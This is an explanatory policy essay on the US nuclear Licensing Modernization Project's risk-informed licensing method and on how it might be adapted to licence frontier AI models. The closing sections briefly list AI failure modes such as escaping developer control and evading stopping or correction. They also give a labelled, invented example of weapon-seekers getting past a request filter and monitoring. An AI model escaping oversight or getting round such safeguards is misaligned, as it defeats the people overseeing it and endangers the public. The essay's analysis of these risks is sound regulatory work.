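# The Licensing Modernization Project as a model for technology-neutral AI licensing

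## What is the Licensing Modernization Project, and what has become of it?

The Licensing Modernization Project (LMP) was a programme that wrote a procedure for licensing nuclear reactors of many different designs. American nuclear utilities led it, and the Department of Energy paid part of the cost. A developer using the procedure identifies the accidents a particular plant could have, estimates how often each would happen and how severe it would be, and derives the plant's safety requirements from the results. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, published the procedure in a document called NEI 18-04. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, endorsed it in June 2020.

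Nuclear engineers call such an approach technology-inclusive, meaning that it specifies a procedure and outcomes but leaves the choice of parts to the designer. The usual term in AI policy is technology-neutral. Both fields face a similar difficulty, which is that a rule that fits one architecture may not fit the next. The architecture of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) may change faster than any reactor's.

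### Rules that fit only water-cooled reactors

A licence is a government's permission to do something otherwise unlawful, usually with conditions attached. Under the traditional American process, a reactor developer needs a construction permit first and an operating licence later. The NRC grants each only after its staff have reviewed the developer's case that the plant will be safe.

All operating US nuclear plants are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant, and the licensing rules were developed around them. Many of those rules are prescriptive, meaning that they specify a feature, a part or a test. A performance-based rule instead sets a result, such as a maximum radiation dose at the edge of the site, and the applicant chooses how to achieve it. Prescriptive rules are easier to check, but they fit badly when the design changes. Some molten-salt reactors, for example,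 carry their fuel dissolved in the coolant and have no fuel rods, so rules about fuel rods do not fit them. Their developers must ask for exemptions, one rule at a time. *Part 53*, an analysis by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, describes this as a structural mismatch and not merely an added burden. The NRC had conceded much the same to Congress in 2012, and its *Part 53* web page repeats the admission that the safety philosophy suits every reactor, while the prescriptive details "clearly focus on the current fleet".

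Reviewers can examine accidents in two ways. In a deterministic analysis, the developer shows under pessimistic assumptions that the plant would survive a prescribed accident, such as a large pipe break, however unlikely that accident is. In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts list everything they can think of that might go wrong, trace what would follow from each event as safeguards succeed or fail, and estimate how often each sequence would occur and how much harm it would do. Deterministic analysis works well when engineers already know which accidents matter, as they do for water-cooled plants after decades of operation. The developer of a new kind of reactor still has to find out which accidents matter, and a PRA is a systematic way to do that.

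Under the LMP method, the developer draws the accident list largely from the PRA and then runs deterministic checks on selected accidents. The NRC endorsed the method in June 2020 by issuing Regulatory Guide 1.233. In that document, *Guidance for a Technology-Inclusive, Risk-Informed, and Performance-Based Methodology* (2020), agency staff acknowledged that the method gives PRA a larger role than existing rules and policy did.

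### How the method came about

The LMP's method is older than the project. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress told the NRC and the Department of Energy to devise a licensing strategy for the Next Generation Nuclear Plant, a planned high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, which they delivered in August 2008. Discussions with NRC staff about how to choose which accidents to analyze for that type of reactor continued for years afterward. The LMP adopted the resulting methods and broadened them to cover other technologies.

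NEI gave the NRC a draft of NEI 18-04, labelled Revision N, and followed it with Revision 1 in August 2019. The covering letter, *Request for NRC Endorsement of NEI 18-04, Rev. 1* (Tschiltz, 2019), described the project as "Southern-led", after the utility Southern Company, and said that the new revision made only editorial changes to the draft that NRC staff had already proposed to endorse. The staff put the method to the commissioners in December 2019, in paper SECY-19-0117. The commissioners approved it on 26 May 2020, and Regulatory Guide 1.233 came out the next month.

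### What the endorsement means in law

Four kinds of document govern an application, and they differ in force. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives the NRC its power to license. Under it, the agency writes regulations, which bind everyone. Until 2026, the reactor licensing rules were in Parts 50 and 52 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Regulatory guides rank lower. They describe methods the NRC staff would accept, but an applicant may use another method that supports the same safety findings. NEI 18-04 is an industry document with no legal force of its own. Its standing comes from the regulatory guide in which the NRC accepted it as "one acceptable method" for reactors not cooled by ordinary water.

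The endorsement makes licensing more predictable for developers. Staff have accepted the method, although they may still dispute how an applicant has carried it out. A developer who followed NEI 18-04 still had to comply with Part 50 or 52 or justify each exemption, but could use the LMP to make a better case for exemptions.

The NRC took "no significant exceptions" to the document and added clarifications, mostly to stop applicants from treating its numbers as legal requirements. Staff stressed that the graph on which developers plot accident frequency against radiation dose does not show legal limits, and warned against using its lowest frequency as a hard cutoff below which accidents can be ignored.

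### The trials and the first applications

Before and during the endorsement, developers tried the method out. The NRC's *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Guidance for Non-LWR Licensing Basis Development* page lists six pilots, with reports from August 2018 to September 2019:

- a gas-cooled pebble-bed reactor
- a design from the company Oklo
- PRISM, a sodium-cooled fast reactor
- Westinghouse's eVinci microreactor
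- a fluoride-cooled high-temperature reactor
- the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment, a research reactor that ran in Tennessee in the 1960s

The variety of designs matters more than the number, since a procedure meant to fit any design has to work for solid and liquid fuel and for several coolants. Tschiltz called the trials with designers "table top exercises" and reported that their lessons went into the text. Such exercises can show whether engineers are able to follow the procedure on a real or historical design, but only an application could show whether a regulator would accept the result.

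TerraPower applied in March 2024 for a permit to build Natrium, a sodium-cooled reactor, at Kemmerer, Wyoming. The NRC confirmed in a Federal Register notice that the application's licensing approach follows NEI 18-04. It was the first power-reactor application to do so, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* of November 2025. The committee is a body of outside experts that by law reviews every application for a power-reactor construction permit or operating licence.

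The agency accepted the application for review on 21 May 2024 and finished its safety evaluation on 1 December 2025 (NRC, 2025), a little over 18 months later. Staff found no safety reason to refuse the permit. The agency had originally scheduled 26 months for the review but cut that to 19, according to the ExchangeMonitor's *NRC to review TerraPower's construction application within 19 months* (2025).

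The next application was for the Long Mott Generating Station, four of X-energy's gas-cooled Xe-100 reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas. The NRC's *Long Mott Generating Station Xe-100 Power Reactor Application Documents* page dates the application to 31 March 2025 and its acceptance for review to 12 May. The NRC issued the construction permit in November 2026, about 18 months after acceptance. It was the first for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in the United States in nearly 60 years, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026).

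The evidence that Long Mott used the LMP method is less direct than for Kemmerer, because it comes from the developer's side. *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Design Process Flow for Structures* (Dorvash, Cappa and colleagues, 2025), three of whose authors work at X-energy, describes designing the Xe-100's reactor building to be consistent with the LMP framework. This shows that the method shaped the design, but not how much of the application relies on it.

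The two review times also do not prove that the method speeds up licensing. Power Magazine attributes Long Mott's timetable to the 18-month limit set by an executive order in May 2025, and the NRC shortened the Kemmerer schedule only weeks after that order.

The difficulties are better documented. NRC staff read TerraPower's draft before it was filed. Their *Preapplication Readiness Assessment Report for Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1* (2024) identifies no outright gaps but lists 30 items that needed more justification or information. Staff could not always tell which extra requirements applied to which equipment, or how TerraPower had arrived at some of its uncertainties. The draft also relied on 14 topical reports, which set out methods of analysis for separate approval. TerraPower had submitted 12, and staff had completed a safety evaluation of one.

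The advisory committee supported the permit and judged TerraPower's use of the method acceptable "at this stage of licensing". The LMP method sets no dose limit for accident sequences less frequent than about once in two million years, but the developer must still look for "cliff-edge effects", where a small change in conditions makes the outcome much worse. The committee, however, found the application unclear on those effects and on the criteria for judging such rare sequences. TerraPower replied that it would examine any scenario above a lower frequency threshold, and any scenario with a very large dose regardless of frequency. The committee also noted that the preliminary safety report did not discuss the uncertainties or margins in some of the most complex calculations.

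The estimates can determine which accidents a safety case covers. Designers of earlier sodium-cooled reactors had to consider a hypothetical accident in which the core melts, rearranges itself and releases a burst of energy. TerraPower left that accident out of its safety case because it did not count as credible under the LMP process. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards thought it reasonable to expect that TerraPower could justify this, given the reactor's metal fuel and two independent shutdown mechanisms, but postponed its own judgement until the operating-licence review.

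Dorvash and colleagues write that the PRA is supposed to inform the design, but that developers have to make early, irreversible choices about buildings before a detailed analysis exists. They say the guidance gives few details on how to set structural criteria in the meantime, so they began with rough, somewhat conservative assumptions, wrote them down and refined them as the analysis matured.

### Part 53 and the cost of PRA

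Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) recounts that Congress directed the NRC in 2019 to write a technology-inclusive set of regulations. Those regulations, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. They are optional, and applicants can still use Parts 50 and 52, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains. The NRC describes Part 53's treatment of risk as "largely based" on the LMP methodology. That methodology had been one acceptable way to meet rules meant for other reactors, and it is now the model for a separate set of rules that water-cooled designs can also use.

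The NRC stepped back from the LMP in one respect, by letting an applicant under Part 53 use a PRA, some other systematic risk evaluation, or a combination. While drafting the rule, the agency held public meetings in 2021 and 2022 on simplified PRAs, on analysing a single worst-case accident instead, and on other alternatives. The Breakthrough Institute welcomed the final wording because some technologies lack the data or operating history that a full PRA needs.

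Besides analysts' time, a PRA requires data on how often pumps, valves and people fail, and much of that data does not yet exist for a first-of-a-kind reactor. The standard for a good PRA is also unsettled. The NRC issued its guide on acceptable PRAs for reactors not cooled by ordinary water in March 2022 for a two-year trial. In August 2026 the NRC (2026) reissued the guide with minimal changes, still for trial use. The NRC has half a century of experience with PRA and chose not to make PRA compulsory, which is a reason for caution in any field with less data.

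### The overhaul of 2026

The NRC issued Part 53 during a wholesale revision of its regulations, which President Trump ordered on 23 May 2025 in Executive Order 14300. The main proposal on reactor licensing is the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, on which public comment closed on 31 August 2026, according to PolicyRisk. It would let applicants on the older licensing routes propose their own risk-informed criteria in place of prescriptive ones, and depart from the general design criteria without seeking exemptions. The NRC estimates net savings of $1.86 billion for itself and the industry. In a separate final rule of October 2026, the NRC let applicants rely on earlier authorisations of a design by the Department of Energy or the Department of War.

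None of this has displaced Regulatory Guide 1.233 so far. The NRC's page on the project, last updated in August 2026, still presents the guide as current. In June, the NRC (2026) also endorsed an industry method for evaluating changes to a plant, and the draft guide for that method had listed NEI 18-04 as related guidance. Conflicting definitions are the most likely source of trouble. The proposed overhaul would define "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" in Part 50, and a draft guide would set thresholds for each. NEI 18-04 already defines both terms. If the final thresholds don't match its definitions, the NRC will have to revise Regulatory Guide 1.233 or explain how the two schemes fit together.

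The order also directed the NRC to reduce the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum that the law requires, and to limit the committee's licensing reviews to issues that are truly novel or noteworthy. The committee must still report on each application. It said its Kemmerer review concentrated on "unique, novel, and/or noteworthy" areas.

Critics such as Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, think these changes sacrifice safety review for speed. The group commented on the Part 53 proposal, which drew 152 submissions (NRC, 2026). The critics can point to the NRC's review of the first LMP application, which the agency shortened while important analyses were still unfinished. Part 53 also drops the single-failure criterion, a long-standing requirement that safety systems keep working when any one component fails, whatever that component's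 contribution to overall risk.

The NRC answers that risk evaluation, defence in depth (several independent layers of protection) and performance monitoring together serve the purpose of the old criterion, while focusing attention on what matters most. Nuclear Engineering International quoted its chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying of Part 53 that the agency was "keeping safety at the forefront", but this is an assurance rather than evidence. The advisory committee's report carries more weight because its members looked at an actual design and expected it to be safer than earlier sodium-cooled reactors. However, they relied on a preliminary analysis and left the completed PRA, the uncertainties and the excluded core accident for the operating-licence review. By then the plant may be largely built, and refusing a licence will be much harder than refusing a permit would have been.

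## How does the method decide what a reactor must withstand?

A developer using the LMP method draws up a list of possible accidents while designing the reactor. NEI's *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Technology Inclusive Guidance for Advanced Reactor Licensing Basis Development* (2019) divides the work into ten tasks, most of which the developer repeats at each stage of design until the list stops changing. The final list contains the licensing basis events, which are all the event sequences that the design and its licence must take into account.

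That text is Revision 0, but its most important numbers match those the NRC gave when describing the endorsed Revision 1: the cutoff for rare events, the limits on total risk and the tests of significance.

### Building the list

Designers draw up the first list using engineering judgement, based on experience with earlier reactors and on structured exercises such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. The list does not have to be complete, because its purpose is to give the designers something to design against.

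Analysts then use the PRA to test and extend the list. They first identify every place in the plant that holds radioactive material, the barriers around each, and the equipment and operator actions that protect those barriers. Next they look for anything that could defeat that protection, which gives them the initiating events that start the sequences. Any reactor has to control the heat it generates, remove that heat and contain its radioactive material, so analysts can start from the same three functions whatever the coolant or fuel.

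NEI considers a PRA the only tool that can systematically find the events specific to a new design, but an early PRA is crude. In *Use of PRA to Select Licensing Basis Events*, Fleming, Wallace and Afzali (2018) expect the first version to cover only faults inside the plant at full power, using generic failure data and producing estimates accurate to an order of magnitude. Analysts add fires and floods once they have drawings of the layout and cable routes, and earthquakes once they know the site.

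*Modernization of Technical Requirements for Licensing of Advanced Non-Light Water Reactors* (Moe, 2020), the project's report on PRA, relays a reviewer's point that gas-cooled and sodium-cooled reactors have a long history of PRA, while other advanced designs are at a much earlier stage. Fleming and colleagues answer that the first PRA of a water-cooled reactor used no data from operating plants either. Analysts can therefore start without operating data, but their early estimates may still be wrong.

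### Sorting by frequency

A PRA produces many sequences, so analysts group them into families. Sequences in a family start in a similar way, challenge the same safety functions, end in the same state and release similar material, if any. Each family gets the combined frequency of its members. Otherwise, a developer could split one fairly likely accident into many variants that each appear too rare to matter.

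The developer then sorts the families by mean frequency per plant-year, counting all the reactors at a plant together:

- **Anticipated operational occurrences** happen at least once in 100 years (10⁻² a year or more), so operators should expect to see some during the plant's life.
- **Design basis events** happen between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years (10⁻² to 10⁻⁴). Fleming and colleagues describe them as events that one plant should not expect but that a fleet might see. A hundred plants running for 50 years would have about five events of a kind that occurs once in 1,000 plant-years.
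- **Beyond-design-basis events** are rarer still, down to about once in two million years (5×10⁻⁷).

Many families involve no release at all. They stay on the list because they show which equipment prevented one.

Since the frequencies are estimates, analysts also calculate a range for each, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the range crosses the boundary between two categories, the developer must assess the family in both. For example, a family with a mean of 2×10⁻² and a range from 5×10⁻³ to 6×10⁻² counts as both an anticipated occurrence and a design basis event.

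The category matters because each design basis event gives rise to a design basis accident, a harsher version of the same event. When engineers analyse the event, they include everything in the plant that would respond. When they analyse the accident, which is the method's deterministic check, they count only on safety-related equipment, the class with the strictest requirements. They also use conservative assumptions, and even the 95th-percentile dose must stay within the 25 rem that NRC regulations allow at the site boundary.

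The developer treats earthquakes, floods and other external hazards separately, setting a design level for each. Safety-related equipment must keep working up to that level. Where suitable methods exist, the PRA must also cover hazards that exceed it.

### The frequency-consequence target

To judge how much each family matters, the developer plots its frequency against the radiation dose that a person at the site boundary would receive in the 30 days after a release begins. Doses are in rem; natural background radiation gives a person about 0.025 rem in 30 days. The frequency-consequence target is a line across this graph. NEI drew it by taking points from existing rules and goals and joining them with straight lines on logarithmic scales.

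| Frequency per plant-year | Target dose (rem) | Basis | Frequency × dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | Annual limit on public exposure in 10 CFR Part 20 | 0.1 |
| 10⁻¹ | 1 | The same annual limit, spread over ten years | 0.1 |
| 10⁻² | 1 | Environmental Protection Agency guide for emergency protective action | 0.01 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 25 | Accident dose limit in 10 CFR 50.34 | 0.0025 |
| 5×10⁻⁷ | 750 | NRC safety goal for early deaths | 0.0004 |

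The target dose rises as events become rarer, but below a frequency of 10⁻² it rises more slowly than the frequency falls. A severe accident therefore has to be disproportionately rare, which NEI describes as risk aversion.

The last point is the least closely tied to its source. NEI chose 750 rem so that no single family of event sequences would exceed the safety goal for early health effects, which allows people near the plant an average risk of early death of 5×10⁻⁷ a year. A dose that high would probably be fatal, so it is consistent with a limit on early deaths. But NRC staff noted that the point does not directly represent the safety goal, which developers must check separately.

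The NRC does not accept the line as a legal limit, partly because its points no longer mean what they meant in the regulations. The 0.1 rem in Part 20, for instance, limits a person's combined exposure from all releases in a year, whereas on the graph it applies to one family of events. NEI had to change the units, periods and distances to put every event on the same scale. NEI does not treat the line as a limit either, because it holds that risk evaluation is not pass-or-fail. It labelled the two sides of the line "Increasing Risk" and "Decreasing Risk", and uses the line to decide which events, equipment and operating programmes deserve attention.

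In practice, the line constrains designs more than this suggests. NEI describes keeping every family inside it as a design objective, and equipment needed to do so automatically faces extra requirements. A developer with a family above the line would not be breaking a rule, but would have to justify the result thoroughly.

Because the line applies to one family at a time, a plant could have hundreds of families just inside it and still be dangerous overall. Three cumulative limits address this:

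- Events that give more than 0.1 rem at the site boundary may occur no more than once per plant-year in total.
- The average risk of early death for people within 1 mile of the boundary may not exceed 5×10⁻⁷ a year.
- The average risk of death from a later cancer for people within 10 miles may not exceed 2×10⁻⁶ a year.

The first mainly controls frequent small releases, and the other two control rare large ones. NRC staff do refer to these as acceptance criteria.

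### A worked example

Suppose a reactor loses its main cooling 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years. A backup system usually takes over and nothing escapes. That sequence is an anticipated occurrence with no dose.

The backup fails 1 time in 100. Losing both therefore has a frequency of 0.05 × 0.01 = 5×10⁻⁴ a year, or once in 2,000 years, which makes it a design basis event. A passive system, which needs no power or operator, then removes enough heat to hold the dose at the boundary to 2 rem.

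The target dose at that frequency lies between 1 rem at 10⁻² and 25 rem at 10⁻⁴. The frequency is 20 times lower than 10⁻², which puts it 65% of the way from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ on a logarithmic scale. The target is therefore 25 to the power 0.65, or about 8 rem, and the event's dose of 2 rem is well below it.

The event still counts as risk-significant. A family is risk-significant if its dose exceeds 0.0025 rem, about a tenth of a month's background radiation, and its frequency is at least 1% of the frequency on the line at that dose. At 2 rem the line is at about 3.7×10⁻³ a year, so the threshold is about 3.7×10⁻⁵, and the event is more than ten times as frequent as that. Developers must also run this test with 95th-percentile values, which makes a poorly understood event harder to dismiss as insignificant.

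The margin is also smaller than it looks. If the frequency estimate were ten times too low, as an early PRA's could be, the true frequency would be 5×10⁻³. The target at that frequency is only 1.6 rem, which the event's dose would exceed.

Suppose the passive system also fails, 1 time in 1,000, and the dose is then 200 rem. The frequency is 5×10⁻⁷ a year, the bottom of the beyond-design-basis range. NEI's table of definitions applies that cutoff to the mean frequency, but elsewhere NEI, like the NRC, applies it to the 95th percentile. The 95th percentile of such an uncertain estimate might be 2×10⁻⁶, which would keep this sequence on the list.

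If the passive system were ten times more reliable, the sequence would probably drop off the list, but the developer must still keep such sequences in the PRA and use them to look for cliff-edge effects. For example, the passive system might draw in air through vents just above the highest flood in the design. A slightly higher flood would block them, and the dose would jump from 2 rem to 200. The average frequency doesn't show this, so analysts have to vary the conditions and see what happens.

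The multiplication also assumes that the backup and the passive system fail independently. If 1 in 100 backup failures had a cause that also disabled the passive system, the frequency of the 200-rem release would rise from 5×10⁻⁷ to about 5.5×10⁻⁶, above the line's limit of 3.9×10⁻⁶ for that dose. NEI expects the PRA to include such common-cause failures, but analysts can include only those they have thought of.

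### Three classes of equipment

The developer next sorts equipment by what it does in these sequences. To decide what belongs in the strictest class, called safety-related, analysts remove one safety function at a time and recalculate the doses. A function is required if, without it, a design basis event would exceed the target or a design basis accident would exceed 25 rem. The designer then chooses which available equipment will perform each required function.

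In the example, the 2-rem event would become a 200-rem event without passive heat removal, so that function is required. Because the backup has already failed in that event, the passive system is the only candidate to perform it. Besides having enough capacity, the system must fail less than about 1 time in 130 to keep the 200-rem release inside the line.

The backup belongs to the middle class, non-safety-related with special treatment. If it always failed, the plant would have a 2-rem release every 20 years, and the target at that frequency is 1 rem. Equipment also belongs in this class if it contributes significantly to one of the cumulative limits, or if the plant needs it for defence in depth. Everything else is non-safety-related with no special treatment and only has to meet ordinary industrial standards.

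Special treatment means assurance beyond normal industrial practice. Both upper classes need reliability targets, a maintenance programme to meet them and performance monitoring. Safety-related equipment also needs, among other things, earthquake testing and protection against external hazards. NRC staff added that anything essential to equipment in the upper classes, including human actions, should be classified to match, even if the PRA does not model it.

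These classes save effort on equipment that matters little, but they depend on the analysis being right. If the PRA leaves out a sequence, the equipment that would stop it may end up in the bottom class. The NRC warned that "safety-related" has a different meaning here than in its regulations, so the list of safety-related equipment for a new reactor may differ from what an inspector of water-cooled plants would expect.

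### Defence in depth and the single-failure criterion

The defence-in-depth review is meant to catch what the numbers miss. The developer examines each licensing basis event against five layers, which NEI adapted from the International Atomic Energy Agency:

1. Prevent abnormal operation and initiating events.
2. Return the plant to normal after a disturbance, before it becomes a design basis event.
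3. Perform the required safety functions and prevent anything worse.
4. Keep radioactive material contained.
5. Prevent harm to public health.

For each event, the plant should have at least two independent features that meet the guidelines for these layers, and the developer must confirm that safety never depends on one feature or programme alone. The imaginary reactor might not meet this requirement, because once its main and backup cooling have failed, it has only the passive system to prevent a very large release. An estimated reliability of 999 in 1,000 for that system would not be enough, because the estimate could be wrong. The developer might need to add another means of cooling or show that the fuel or the building would retain most of the radioactive material.

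A panel of experts from several disciplines makes these judgements. The panel asks whether the list of events is complete, whether analysts have understood the uncertainties and looked properly for cliff edges, and whether the equipment is classified correctly. It can call for changes to the design, the PRA, the classification or how the plant will operate. It also compares each event with the target twice, first using mean values and then 95th-percentile values.

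In the project's final report, *Modernization of Technical Requirements for Licensing of Advanced Non-Light Water Reactors*, Moe and Afzali (2020) hope that this procedure will give a more objective answer to an old question about defence in depth, "When is enough, enough?" The procedure requires the developer to record the reasoning. But NEI acknowledges that the panel relies more on judgement when it assesses the adequacy of training, maintenance and similar programmes than when it assesses hardware. The panel is also part of the developer's decision process, so the independent check comes only when the NRC reviews the application.

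Like Part 53, the method has no single-failure criterion. NEI considered the criterion unnecessary for reactors that combine several kinds of safety feature and undergo a defence-in-depth review. NRC staff agreed, mainly because the method already examines combinations of failures over a wide range of frequencies and sets reliability targets. In 2003, the commissioners had approved replacing the criterion with a reliability-based one. A developer who uses another method must still apply the criterion or justify leaving it out.

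The worked example shows why the staff thought they could do without the single-failure criterion. An engineer applying it would assume that main cooling is lost and that one more component fails, perhaps in the backup. The analysis would stop there, before the third failure, which causes the 200-rem release. It would also treat a component that fails once in a million demands the same as one that fails once in a hundred. But the criterion required no probability estimates, so it gave some protection even when nobody knew how often components failed. Without it, that protection has to come from the defence-in-depth review, especially the requirement for two independent features.

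## What would a frontier AI licence built the same way contain?

A developer would need an AI licence before training or releasing a particular model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for such a system in the United States, calls this approval regulation. Under it, a firm cannot legally sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments showing that it is safe. New drugs and aircraft types already need this kind of approval.

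*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) presented licensing as one way to enforce safety standards, alongside a supervisory authority that could penalise firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggested introducing licensing gradually. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval both to train and to release models.

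### Current law and the bills before Congress

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a licence to release a frontier model. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for national security assessments and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before deployment. Mills also reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic the same month that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. Export licences control where a model may go, but they do not govern its release at home.

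California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, whose requirements the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to wait for approval. China's 2023 rules come closer to licensing. They require companies whose generative AI services could sway public opinion to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms.

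Three American proposals from 2026 would go further than current US law:

- **The Sanders–Casar bill.** Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled it in September. Developers would submit plans before development and need final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave it long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress.
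- **The Senate draft.** Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that a company could challenge the decision in federal court. This would be a veto and not a licence, since a developer could go ahead unless the government objected.
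- **The FRONTIER Act.** Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July with four co-sponsors from both parties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a system that would license independent verification organisations, which would then assess the largest developers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

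Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### The case against licensing

A licence takes roughly the same effort for a large firm as for a small one, so it can protect established companies from new competitors. Belfield responds that only a few companies can already afford frontier training, that compliance would add a small fraction to the cost, and that smaller models would be exempt. This is convincing only while dangerous capabilities remain expensive to develop. If they became cheap, a regulator would have to exempt some dangerous models or extend the burden to small developers.

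Another objection is that regulators come to depend on the firms they regulate, which have more money and expertise. The FRONTIER Act would have the Comptroller General report to Congress every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the AI industry. Such reports could expose a lack of independence but would not correct it, and each developer would still choose and pay its own verifier.

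Delay is the most practical worry. The NRC took about 18 months to review TerraPower's application, and AI developers may release several generations of models in that time. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator do much of its work during development instead of waiting until the model is finished. A deadline would also help, but it would give the regulator less time to find problems. The 1938 US drug law gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. AI developers also update models after release, so a regulator would have to decide which updates needed new approval. The FRONTIER Act leaves the definition of a "substantial" modification to later rules.

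### Where present rules depend on the technology

Most frontier AI rules apply only above a certain amount of training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, classes general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk. The FRONTIER Act would start at 10²⁶, the same threshold as California's 2025 law, SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would also place heavier duties on developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and still heavier duties on those that had spent at least $10 billion. Each tier would also have a minimum revenue.

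Regulators like compute because they can measure it, and even forecast it, before a model exists. But Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call it a very imperfect proxy for risk, and Anderljung and colleagues note that better data and algorithms can also produce a state-of-the-art model. Belfield put GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2×10²⁵ operations, already above the EU threshold, and thought a run of 2×10²⁹ possible by 2030, which would be 2,000 times the American threshold. A fixed threshold may therefore catch more and more ordinary models while missing a dangerous one built efficiently. The summary of the FRONTIER Act provides for raising the thresholds by rule but not for lowering them, and raising them would help only with the ordinary models.

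The comparison with reactor rules is imperfect, because a compute threshold determines who must follow the rules, not what makes a model safe. Koessler and colleagues recommend using it only as a first filter. A requirement to fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, an example from *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), is closer to a rule about fuel rods. It would prescribe one training technique and become obsolete when developers moved to another. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles under close supervision and adding specific rules as knowledge improves.

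### Functions and sequences

None of these proposals uses the LMP method. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history, including some on reactor safety regulation, and describes none that adopts the method. Transferring it step by step therefore means building something new from pieces that were designed for other purposes.

*Certified Safe* supplies an outer structure for the licence, adapted from the approval of aircraft types. Before training, the regulator would issue an authorisation covering the model, the timetable, its expected capabilities and its security. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for legal deployment in a "certification basis", and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. After successful tests, the regulator would issue a deployment card with the conditions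 of use. *Certified Safe* treats choosing a specific and comprehensive list of requirements as a major unsolved problem. The LMP method would fit at this step, because it is a procedure for choosing requirements.

The first task would be to state safety functions that apply to any architecture. For a reactor these are controlling heat, removing it and containing radioactive material. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk suggests an AI counterpart, because it covers help with weapons, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and escape from its developer's or user's control. A developer would then have to do four things:

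- withhold dangerous help from people who would misuse it
- keep the system's own actions within what people have authorised
- keep the ability to stop and correct it
- protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft

These functions would still make sense if developers replaced today's neural networks with something else. But they have a weaker basis than the reactor functions, which follow from the physics of fission, because they reflect only the harms that lawmakers and researchers have thought of so far.

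Analysts would next list the sequences of events that could make each function fail. AI developers already test models for dangerous capabilities, and Koessler and colleagues recommend risk models that trace the path from a risk factor to a harm. The field lacks a shared catalogue that follows each path through the success or failure of every safeguard, as a PRA does. A capability test may show that a model can help with a weapon, but not how often someone would ask for that help, get past the safeguards and use the answer.

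### A unit of harm and a unit of exposure

Radiation dose lets a nuclear engineer compare a small leak and a meltdown on one scale. The nearest equivalent in the AI proposals is the FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This is only a threshold, so an event that killed 40 people would not count, and one that killed 50,000 would count the same as one that killed 50. A developer could measure severity in deaths, but would need a way to convert financial losses to the same unit, and some harms, such as the loss of control over a system, have no obvious unit.

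AI also differs from a reactor because it can increase risks that already exist, such as cyberattacks, whereas a radioactive release could not happen without the plant. Koessler and colleagues therefore express a possible threshold as a limit, in percentage points, on the increase in the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of damage. The FRONTIER Act likewise counts only harm to which a model "materially contributes". An analyst assessing an AI model would have to estimate what would happen both with and without it.

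For AI, the equivalent of a plant-year might be one year of a model's operation, counting every copy and every user. A risk per conversation would be misleading, because a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster in each would mean about one disaster a day for a service that handled a billion conversations a day. Even a yearly count would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody would know how many copies were running.

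### A sequence with invented numbers

Suppose people make ten serious attempts a year to get a model's help with a biological weapon. A request filter fails to stop 1 attempt in 100. Staff who monitor accounts then miss 1 in 10 of the attempts that get through. The frequency of undetected help is 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year, or once in 100 years.

In the LMP method, that is exactly on the boundary between an anticipated operational occurrence and a design basis event. Any realistic uncertainty range would cross the boundary, so the developer would have to assess the sequence in both categories. If the filter were the only safeguard in the strictest class, the developer would also have to assume that the monitoring did nothing when carrying out the deterministic check for design basis events.

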